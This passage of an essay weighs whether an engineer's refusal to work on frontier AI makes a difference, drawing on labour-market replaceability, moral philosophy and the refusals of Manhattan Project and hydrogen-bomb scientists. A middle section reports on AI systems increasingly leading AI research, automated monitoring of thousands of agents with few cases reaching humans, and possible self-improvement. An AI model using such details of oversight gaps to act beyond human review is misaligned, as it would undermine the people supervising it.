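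Whether one engineer's refusal changes anything depends on two elasticities. When the wage rises by 1%, the number of willing workers rises by *s*%, where *s* is the elasticity of supply, and the number of workers employers want falls by *d*%, where *d* is the size of the elasticity of demand. Suppose *L* people do the work and one of them leaves.

- Employers are now a worker short, and bid the wage up by a small fraction *x*.
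- The higher wage attracts *sLx* new workers.
- It also makes employers give up *dLx* posts.
- The market settles when the posts given up equal the one leaver minus the newcomers, so *dLx* = 1 − *sLx*, which makes *Lx* equal to 1/(*s* + *d*).

Total labour therefore falls by *d*/(*s* + *d*) of a worker, and newcomers replace the remaining *s*/(*s* + *d*). If, for illustration, *s* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, total labour falls by a third of a worker and newcomers replace the other two thirds.

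One person's refusal doesn't reduce labour at all if employers insist on a fixed number of staff whatever the wage (*d* = 0), or if a queue of equally good people would do the work for a penny more (*s* is very large). Britain's training places for doctors and barristers come close to this, because their number is roughly fixed. Labour falls by one worker if higher pay would draw nobody else into the work (*s* = 0), or if employers won't pay any more for it (*d* is very large).

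For jobs in between, 80,000 Hours guesses that one person's choice changes the number of workers in the field by less than half a worker in banking and consultancy, where people move easily between industries, and by more than half in charities, where people want that kind of work specifically. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the organisation, put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 of a worker in a comment under Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*.

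Measured elasticities don't narrow this down much. One study of nurses estimated the elasticity of supply to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later study estimated it at 0.1. If *d* is 0.5, a hospital that loses a nurse ends up short by 0.12 of a nurse when the elasticity is 3.8 and by 0.83 when it is 0.1. Because the estimates for nurses vary this much, a confident figure for AI researchers deserves little trust.

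The effect of refusing also depends on whether an engineer objects to one company or to the whole industry. The supply of labor to a single firm is far more elastic than the supply to an industry, because the firm can hire from its competitors. If an engineer leaves Google and Google replaces her with someone from OpenAI, Google has lost little, but OpenAI is now short an engineer. If she left because of Google's military contracts, her leaving did almost nothing about them. If she objected to the race between developers, the industry may have lost most of the labor she supplied.

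The formula treats all workers as equally good and all replacement as instant. Suppose instead that newcomers do only 80% as much work as the person who left. If each departure brings in two thirds of a newcomer on average, the loss is 1 − ⅔ × 0.8, or 0.47 of a worker instead of 0.33. Delay adds to the loss. If a company needs six months to hire an engineer's successor and the successor needs another six to learn the job, the company loses up to a year of the engineer's work even if the successor is just as good. Because frontier developers release new models every few months, such a delay matters more to them than it would to companies in most industries.

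George's rival was also keener than George. Suppose each replacement would do *h* times as much harm as the engineer herself, and the market replaces a fraction *r* of her. If she stays, she does 1 unit of harm, and if she leaves, her replacements do *rh*. Leaving is therefore better as long as *h* is less than 1/*r*. With two thirds of her replaced, her successors would have to be more than one and a half times as harmful before her leaving made things worse. With 95% replaced, they would need to be only about 5% more harmful. So the argument that a conscientious engineer should stay to keep out someone worse needs either nearly complete replacement or a much worse replacement. (It is different for someone whose work does more good than harm, as many safety researchers believe of theirs. Her leaving is a loss even if nobody replaces her.)

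What the refuser does next can matter more than any of this. Derek Parfit gave an example in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A hundred miners are trapped underground, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that saves them. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. Parfit says you should go, because the miners will be saved without you and the ten others need your help. He rejects the argument that you should stay because your share of the rescue would be a quarter of a hundred lives, or 25.

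An engineer whom a company can fully replace can leave to work for a regulator or an independent safety group without harming anything she cared about in her old job. If she joins a rival frontier developer instead, her move does not reduce the number of engineers in the race.

### Thresholds and expected value

A third of a worker is an average. Companies hire and lose whole engineers, and most departures probably change nothing that anyone would notice. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether an act that is unlikely to make a noticeable difference can still be wrong because of its effects.

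Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) describes a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. On the second, each takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now every bandit can say that nobody would notice the loss of a single bean. Glover thought this excuse absurd, and held that each bandit had done a hundredth of the harm to each villager. He did not extend this to cases with a sharp cut-off, such as an election, where a vote either changes the result or doesn't.

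Parfit went further, arguing that an act with no harmful effect by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter has made a difference, yet together they have killed him. Many engineers at a frontier developer could each say truthfully that the next model would come out on time without them. But if they all refused, it would be delayed unless the company could replace its whole staff. George can more easily say that his refusal would make no difference, because somebody is already waiting to take his place, so Parfit's principle is less helpful in judging his case.

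Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. Shelly Kagan built an argument on this in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011). Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises. But each has a 1 in 25 chance of making the sale that triggers an order for 25 more, so buying one chicken increases the expected number raised by one.

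Resignations might work in the same way. A company might be able to absorb nine departures by moving people between teams, but have to delay its next model by ten months whenever a tenth person leaves. An engineer who doesn't know how many people have left since the last delay has a 1 in 10 chance of being the tenth. Her expected effect is therefore a one-month delay, even though nine in ten resignations delay nothing. 80,000 Hours reasons similarly about labour markets, arguing that if one extra worker changes nothing but a thousand do, each has on average a thousandth of the combined effect.

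Mark Budolfson replied in "The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response" (2019) that real businesses keep spare capacity, so the chance that one person's choice changes the outcome can be far smaller than this. Suppose our company keeps spare engineers and starts hiring as soon as numbers dip, so that only one departure in a thousand causes the ten-month delay. The expected delay from leaving is then a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. An engineer who knows about the spare staff isn't justified in using the one-month estimate.

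I think Budolfson's reply is right as far as it goes, but knowing more can also raise the number.

A refusal has much more effect when others have already refused or said that they will. If nine colleagues have just walked out and their employer has hired no replacements, the tenth to leave can expect to cause most of the ten-month delay.

Julia Nefsky raised a different objection to Kagan, who held that wherever many acts together do harm, some particular act must tip the balance. In "Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm" (2011), she replied that there may be no such act, just as no single hair makes the difference between a bald man and one who isn't. Similarly, there could be no one skipped test that turns a careful company into a reckless one, even though a few hundred will. In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), she suggested that an act can help to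 bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, provided that the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people act that way. On this view, an engineer who refuses helps to stop a dangerous model even if it turns out that enough others refused without her, or that too few refused to stop it. But if the model is certain to go ahead however many people refuse, she isn't helping, and Nefsky's view gives her no reason to refuse.

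### Taking part

Christopher Kutz gives a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on making a difference. In *Complicity* (2000), he discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no one crew's bombs mattered much to the firestorm. Kutz thinks the airmen were still accountable for it, because people answer for what a group does when they intentionally take part, and each airman meant to do his share of destroying the city. By the same reasoning, George would share responsibility for making chemical weapons if he took the job, even if someone else would have taken it otherwise.

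This doesn't settle what George should do. If his refusal did speed up the research, his staying out of it would do little for the people the weapons killed. Complicity also requires the group to be doing something wrong, and many at Anthropic would dispute that theirs is. They believe that having a careful company at the front of the race makes everyone safer. If they are right, working there isn't complicity. An engineer who believes that her company is making things worse can't use this defence, even if it could easily replace her.

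### How scarce the engineers are

Frontier developers could replace many of their employees within weeks, but some are almost impossible to replace. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, calls researchers at the leading companies irreplaceable for now, citing "billion-dollar compensation packages" as a sign. Very few people are paid that much, but training a frontier model takes skills that people mostly learn on the job, and only a handful of companies train such models.

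High pay, though, is ambiguous evidence about whether an engineer who leaves would be replaced. It suggests that few others can do the work, which means a low *s* and little replacement, but also that companies will pay almost anything to fill the post, which means a low *d* and a lot of replacement. Salaries could be enormous in either case, but if *s* is 0.1, the industry loses 0.8 of a worker when one leaves if *d* is 0.4, and only a third of a worker if *d* is 0.05.

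The formula may not apply to the rarest specialists. 80,000 Hours describes employers that can't find enough suitable people, so they hire anyone who is good enough. When one of their staff leaves, they have no rejected candidate to hire instead, so they end up with nearly one fewer worker. This is more likely to be true of a senior researcher who can plan a training run than of a new graduate.

80,000 Hours did much to spread the idea of replaceability but later played it down. In its 2015 article *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, Todd wrote that when someone turns down a skilled job, the post often stays empty because nobody suitable is available. He also warned against using replaceability to ignore a job's direct harm. In his comment under Kuhn's post, he said the organisation had never claimed that replaceability cancels the harm of a harmful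 career, only that people usually make less difference than they appear to.

80,000 Hours has advertised jobs at frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and people who share its worries about AI have attacked it for that. They complain that some of the jobs had little to do with safety, that talented recruits speed the companies up, and that a visible safety team helps a company fend off regulation and attract more idealists. Defenders reply that an employee who worries about AI can see what the company is building, talk to the colleagues who build it, and blow the whistle if it behaves recklessly, none of which she could do from outside. They add that she will be in place if the company's politics change.

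Both sides have to be consistent about how easily workers can be replaced. If skilled posts tend to stay empty, a good safety researcher who joins adds nearly a full researcher's work, which is a strong reason to join. But a good engineer who joins to work on capabilities then adds nearly a full engineer's work to the race. An engineer can't claim both that her good influence would be missed and that anyone could have written her code. The two kinds of job may have different labour markets, so it could be reasonable to advise taking one and refusing the other. That advice is harder to apply when one job involves both, such as when a safety team's work also makes a product easier to sell.

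### Whether AI is taking the staff's leverage away

Lovely argues that this scarcity won't last. Researchers at frontier developers are working to automate their own jobs, and if they succeed, he writes, they will lose their leverage before the rest of us lose ours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also describes the company handing a growing share of AI development over to AI, though it doesn't make the point about leverage. It says this trend could end in systems that design their own successors.

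Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, has the best public figure for how much AI development is done by AI. In August, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The figure was under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, though The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* dates the 1% to March. These figures use a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involved. Claude "leads" at level 4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, close collaboration, or above, and none was at level 5.

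Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work comes from Slack messages and other internal records, which its own AI rated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The estimate also covers only one company.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't mean Anthropic could do without 26% of its staff. People still set and supervise Claude's tasks, so if all of Anthropic's researchers walked out, the work that Claude leads would presumably soon stop too. Automation could even give each researcher more leverage for a while. Suppose a company has 100 engineers and AI doubles what each can do. If one leaves and nobody else can supervise her AI agents, the company loses twice as much work as it would have without AI. But if the other 99 can easily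 take on her agents, it loses almost nothing.

The effect of one engineer's refusal therefore depends on how much work one person can supervise. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform in August. One of its monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated review, and only about 50 cases a week go to a human, according to Mint. Monitoring for misbehaviour is easier to automate than directing research, but these figures show how few people a company can use to oversee many agents.

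METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, looked more closely and found that AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this as its main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI's own work on research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which supports Lovely's claim, since a shortage of human supervisors would be such a bottleneck. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

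In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The replacement formula would not capture this loss of leverage, because it measures the change in the number of engineers, while the harm comes from the work. When AI can do an engineer's job, her employer has less need to replace her with a person, so *d* rises and *d*/(*s* + *d*) gets closer to one. Her departure would then reduce the number of engineers by almost one but might not reduce the work at all.

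Lovely is therefore probably right about the direction, but the evidence doesn't show that the peak is near. Staff would keep some influence anyway, because an engineer whose labour no longer matters can still tell the public what she has seen. But a company with fewer people in its laboratories will also have fewer witnesses.

The timing matters most to engineers who plan to stay until the danger is obvious and then refuse. Mowshowitz estimates that, on a naive extrapolation, AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year. He may well be wrong, but the company may no longer need these engineers by the time they refuse.

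## The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The physicists who built the atomic bomb also said that someone else would build it if they didn't, and they had Germany in mind. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that gives the bomb its energy, in Berlin in December 1938. Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist in Britain, helped to work out in 1940 that a bomb was feasible. When people asked why he hadn't dropped the idea then, he answered that some German scientists had very probably had it too, according to Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), a collection of quotations from the participants. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, similarly wrote to the physicist Isidor Rabi that he did not think the Nazis left them any choice.

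By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had learned that Germany was not going to have an atomic bomb. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb with British help, had given competition with Germany as their reason for building it, but historians know of only one who then stopped working on it.

### What the scientists knew about Germany

Germany's leaders decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, and its physicists continued with a small reactor project. The Allies became sure of this only in late 1944, when American investigators found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

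Few of the people building the bomb heard the news. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, told the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, a member of his team, in November, according to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*. But at the project's Chicago laboratory, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that they had feared what the Germans might achieve until the last day of the war in Europe. Robert Wilson, who ran the cyclotron (a particle accelerator) at Los Alamos, says in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview* that he and his colleagues understood at the end of the war how little the Germans had done.

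Most of Rotblat's colleagues therefore had nothing to act on for another six months. Rotblat had already half guessed the truth, though, reasoning that the Germans were unlikely to be ahead if the Americans, with all their money and factories, were taking this long. His colleagues could have reasoned the same way. Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, three months before the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. During those three months, everyone who knew what the project was for knew that its original reason no longer applied.

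### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat did not explain publicly why he had left until he published *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). A museum of nuclear history reprints a long extract from the essay as *Rotblat Account*. He had joined only so that the Allies would have a bomb and could threaten to retaliate if Hitler used one. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes the passage in which he says he never imagined using the bomb, even against Germany.

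In March 1944, over dinner at Chadwick's house, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviets were then dying every day fighting Germany. Rotblat is the only source for the remark, but Groves told a government hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since about two weeks after he took charge. Rotblat also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. When Rotblat heard that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to go home.

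The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick file that accused Rotblat of spying. It claimed that he planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, for what he called a purely altruistic purpose, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. The rest was invented, and he could easily disprove it because the agents had given dates for the conversations they described. The head of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed that Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box containing all his research notes and letters disappeared from the train to New York, and he never got it back.

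No historian has traced any delay in the bomb to Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project. He was one of more than 100,000 people employed on it, and he had been measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission. Chadwick had valued him enough to persuade Groves to waive a rule that members of the British team must be British citizens. But the hardest remaining problem was how to crush a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives, and Rotblat says in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* that this was not his field at all.

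Because Rotblat kept silent, his refusal couldn't inform or persuade anyone either. Wilson was responsible for the cyclotron Rotblat used in his experiments. In Jon Else's documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), which Word and Silence quotes, Wilson said he couldn't understand why he hadn't left when Germany was defeated, and that he knew of no one who had left or suggested leaving.

Rotblat talked with other scientists before and after he left, and pieced together why they had stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and put off discussing the bomb's use until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these three groups together were a minority,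 and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

Of the reasons on Rotblat's list, only the argument about Japan was a new military reason for continuing, and it was a serious one. The scientists' own accounts fit the rest of the list fairly well. The physicist Victor Weisskopf recalled that he had never thought of quitting, and Wilson said that the scientists had carried on like automatons. Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

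Rotblat wrote his account forty years after the events, and his biographer Martin Underwood reports in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) that papers in Rotblat's archive are inconsistent with some of it. Rotblat told his interviewer in 1989 that he had reached Los Alamos in January 1944, but the Department of Energy says he landed in New York in mid-February. Nobody disputes that he left before the bomb was finished. Leaving did his career no visible harm, although colleagues who did not know why he had left had no reason to hold it against him. He took charge of nuclear physics at Liverpool University and in 1949 became a professor at a London medical college.

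### Whether Rotblat was alone

In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Several other scientists refused to join at all, so some tributes are wrong to shorten this to the claim that he was the only scientist who refused to work on the bomb.

Lise Meitner, who with Frisch had given the first physical explanation of fission, was in exile in Sweden when the British asked her to join their bomb project. She answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb" (Watkins 2011, *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb*). Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome on the experiments that led towards the bomb, went to Laval University in Quebec instead of joining him on the Manhattan Project. He told his former colleagues that he objected to using nuclear research for war. Watkins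 also names Max Born, who refused to join the British project, and Leon Katz, who improved the accuracy of the US Navy's guns but refused to work on the bomb. Rabi declined to be Oppenheimer's deputy and served only as a consultant, according to Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!*.

Nobody has shown that any of these refusals slowed the bomb. Watkins argues that nobody could have built it if every scientist had refused, and that the refusers were right because Germany never built one. The first claim is true, but each refuser could decide only for themselves. The second relies on hindsight, since Germany had some of the world's best physicists in 1941 and a refuser could not have known that they would fail. Meitner said she objected to the bomb itself, so her objection didn't depend on a guess about what Germany would do.

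Born also advised his colleague Klaus Fuchs not to work on the bomb. Fuchs took the job anyway and gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design that probably saved its physicists a year or two. His decision to join changed the arms race more than any of these people's refusals did.

Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned after about six weeks in 1943, mainly because he objected to Groves's secrecy rules. Rotblat is the only person historians know of who left for moral reasons, but it is hard to check further whether he was the only one. The security officers had approved a false explanation for his departure, that he was worried about his family, and anyone else who left on the same terms would have been recorded as leaving for the same reason.

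### Objecting from inside

Wilson had been a pacifist before the war. Early in 1945 he put up notices at Los Alamos for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held it anyway, and about twenty people, including Oppenheimer, came to a cyclotron building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

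By Wilson's account, Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. Governments were due to meet in San Francisco on April 25 to set up the United Nations, and Oppenheimer argued that they needed to know an atomic bomb was possible before they planned the peace. The scientists also suspected that the military would keep the weapon secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it. They agreed to build and demonstrate the bomb for the sake of a true peace.

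But the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on June 26, before the first test of the bomb on July 16. The group had already replaced one reason for continuing with another, and it kept working when the second lapsed too. The meeting evidently didn't reach many people. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues began thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

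The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its share of the work by then, so its scientists had more time to think about the consequences. James Franck, a refugee from Germany and a Nobel laureate, had joined on condition that he could give his views to a senior government official before anyone used the bomb. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven that proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

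Franck and colleagues argued that a surprise attack would be a mistake whether or not an agreement on nuclear weapons was possible. If an agreement was possible, an attack would destroy the trust it required. They thought that every power would want to prevent nuclear war and that only a lack of trust stood in the way of an agreement, which would make the situation an assurance game. If no agreement was possible, they thought America should hide its bomb as long as it could, because revealing it would start an arms race. They guessed other countries might then need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the attacks on Japan.

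Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was away. According to the Nuclear Museum, Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project, complained in a cover note that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Compton then sat with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence on the scientific panel that rejected the report because they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Officials who wanted to drop the bomb could therefore say that eminent scientists agreed with them.

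Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped to start the American project in 1939, wrote a petition to President Truman. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he first opposed any use of the bomb but toned the text down over several drafts. Between 65 and 150 people signed each of these at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had rejected them. It was dated July 17 and had 70 signatures, including Szilard's own.

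Military officials stopped people from circulating the petition at Oak Ridge, and it did not circulate at Los Alamos. Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures there, but Oppenheimer, who had just advised the government to use the bomb, persuaded him that scientists should not apply political pressure. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy. Groves held it until August, when one of Stimson's assistants filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

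Reading Szilard's petition might not have changed Truman's decision, because he could have concluded that he had met its conditions. On July 26, America, Britain and China published the Potsdam Declaration, which set out terms and called on Japan to surrender, and the Japanese government ignored it. Szilard could have objected that the terms were not detailed enough, since the declaration mentioned neither the bomb nor the emperor's future.

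Stopping work would have given the scientists more leverage. If enough of the Los Alamos staff had stopped together in May, a delay of a few months could have kept the bomb out of the war, provided Japan surrendered in the meantime. Historians disagree about whether it would have surrendered by then. To organize a stoppage, the staff would have had to know what they were making and be able to discuss it. Groves told each worker only what the job required, and most people on the project did not know they were building a bomb.

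Some of the scientists who objected faced consequences. On July 4, 1945, while the petition was still circulating, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser to look for evidence against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). He never found enough to act on. The other signatories had less protection. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two lists in the same government file that sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date each one left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Few of the signatories worked on weapons after the war. The Nuclear Museum says that some couldn't get security clearance and others didn't want to do weapons work, so we can't tell how many stayed away by choice.

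### The decision on the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 revived an American plan for a hydrogen bomb, which would get much of its energy from fusing light atoms and whose power had no obvious upper limit. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, told Truman that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more. Its report is in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

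The Commission had asked its scientific advisers first. When the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on October 29 and 30, all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted America to renounce it unconditionally. Their statement in *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* said that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage", and that America could set an example that limited war by holding back. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, called the weapon evil "considered in any light", but wanted America to invite other nations to join it in a conditional pledge not to build one. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably be able to detect a test. If the Soviets broke it, America could still retaliate with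 atomic bombs.

The commissioners voted three to two against the hydrogen bomb, while the military and leading members of Congress wanted it. On January 31, 1950, Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked to advise him. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. The officials said yes, and he replied that in that case America had no choice.

In October 1949, Teller, the hydrogen bomb's chief promoter, asked Bethe to return to Los Alamos to work on it. Bethe was tempted but refused after talking with Weisskopf about what a war fought with such weapons would be like. They concluded that even if America won, the world left afterward would not be the one they wanted to preserve. In February 1950, Bethe and eleven other physicists publicly asked the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first.

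The Korean War began in June, and that summer Bethe went to work on the hydrogen bomb after all. He later explained that the war had made a direct conflict with the communist powers seem much closer, and that somebody else would work on the bomb if he didn't. He also thought he might be a force for disarmament if he was at Los Alamos, and he hoped to prove that nobody could make a hydrogen bomb, which would have made both sides safer.

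That last hope ended early in 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses the fusion fuel. Bethe carried on and did much of the theoretical work for the first test. Oppenheimer stopped objecting, and later said that the design was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it.

Bethe's refusal lasted about eight months, at a time when theorists were scarce. Teller published an appeal in March 1950 for physicists to return to the weapons laboratories. In August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) said that "insufficient manpower" was limiting the theoretical work. Refusals therefore deprived the project of labour, which they had not noticeably done in 1944. But the project needed a good idea more than it needed labour. The same report left open whether any hydrogen bomb was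 feasible, and calculations by Ulam, Fermi and others were casting serious doubt on the design that Teller had pursued for years. With more physicists, Los Alamos might have found the right design sooner, or might only have abandoned Teller's sooner. Bethe had returned by the time it found the right design, which it tested about 20 months later.

### Whether the Soviet Union would have held back

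| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb | July 16, 1945 | August 29, 1949 |
| First large thermonuclear test | November 1, 1952: 10.4 megatons, from a device far too big for an aircraft | August 12, 1953: 0.4 megatons, mostly from fission |
| First test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry | March 1, 1954: 15 megatons | November 22, 1955: 1.6 megatons |

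The Soviet Union was nine months behind the United States with a much weaker kind of bomb, and almost 21 months behind with the kind that mattered most. Andrei Sakharov and other Soviet scientists had begun designing a hydrogen bomb in 1948, more than a year before the American decision, so they were not simply responding to Truman. But the Soviet government approved a full programme on February 26, 1950, less than four weeks after Truman announced his.

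Sakharov, who later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from going ahead, and that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history of the Soviet programme, also thought it unlikely that Stalin would have held back in return.

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of America's two weapons laboratories, nevertheless concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the advisory committee had been basically right. He argued that America could safely have waited even if the Soviets did not. It had a large stock of atomic bombs, and in November 1952 it tested a half-megaton one, more powerful than the thermonuclear device the Soviets tested the following year. York thought that if America had started work on a hydrogen bomb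 only after that Soviet test, it could have caught up before the delay put it in danger.

York and Sakharov can both be right. Stalin would probably have built the hydrogen bomb anyway, and America could probably have safely let him build it first. Truman asked only whether the Russians could build it, and treated the answer as proof that America had to build it at once, without asking how much being second would harm it. In the terms of the race models, he assumed that slowing down unilaterally would be disastrous, but York's figures suggest that it wouldn't have been.

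Nobody presented Fermi and Rabi's proposal to Stalin, so we don't know how the Soviet Union would have responded. In 1952 a State Department panel, also chaired by Oppenheimer, suggested postponing the first American hydrogen bomb test to leave time to seek a ban on such tests. The government went ahead with the test. Two years later the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, after a hearing that focused heavily on his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

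### Pugwash

Rotblat's admirers often say that his refusal mattered most because of what he did afterwards. After the war he decided that his argument for deterrence had been wrong, because Hitler would have used a bomb whatever the consequences. Underwood (2009) writes in *Joseph Rotblat* that Rotblat proposed a moratorium on research related to nuclear weapons, which his colleagues at Liverpool seem to have welcomed. His harshest critics were left-wing physicists such as Patrick Blackett and Cecil Powell. Underwood says they objected that a moratorium would leave America with a monopoly until the Soviets had bombs as well.

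Rotblat then helped found an association of British atomic scientists and sent an exhibition on nuclear energy round the country by train. Through this work he met the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and in 1957 they helped launch the Pugwash conferences, named after the Nova Scotia village where the first one was held. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War, many of them government advisers, could talk there in private. Before the partial test ban of 1963, they discussed how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In 1964, American participants tried to persuade sceptical Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The two governments limited these defences by treaty in 1972. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that such contacts influenced Soviet policy, especially when the scientists could reach the leadership. Rotblat and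 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

It is unclear how much of this resulted from Rotblat's leaving Los Alamos. He says that working on the bomb changed the course of his life, and he would have had that experience even if he had stayed until August 1945. Nobody joined Pugwash because of his example, since he kept his reasons for leaving from the public for another 28 years. Szilard and Weisskopf, who had both worked on the bomb until the end of the war, also attended the first Pugwash conference, as did Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report.

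Bethe also partly fulfilled his hope of becoming a force for disarmament. He led a government study of a test ban in 1958, advised the American negotiators in Geneva, and argued publicly for the treaty of 1963. His years of weapons work helped him get a hearing in Washington, which counts in favour of his decision to go back, though by then he had also helped to build the bomb whose tests he was trying to stop.

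## Factory refusals at Polaroid and Rolls-Royce in the 1970s

Unlike most of the people who worked on the atomic bomb, employees of two companies in the 1970s found out what their work was for and objected. At Polaroid, the American instant-camera maker, two employees campaigned against the company's sales in South Africa. At a Rolls-Royce factory in Scotland, engineers refused to repair engines for the Chilean air force. Polaroid took seven years to leave South Africa, but work on the Chilean engines stopped almost at once.

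### Polaroid in South Africa

Under apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule, Black people had to carry a passbook that controlled where they could live and work. It held the bearer's photograph, tax and residence records, and an employer's signature for every month. In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a young chemist at Polaroid in Massachusetts, and her partner Ken Williams, a photographer there, came across a mock-up of an identity card for South Africa's Department of Mines. They discovered that the South African state was using Polaroid's camera system to make passbook photographs, according to Democracy Now!'s *Polaroid & Apartheid* (2013).

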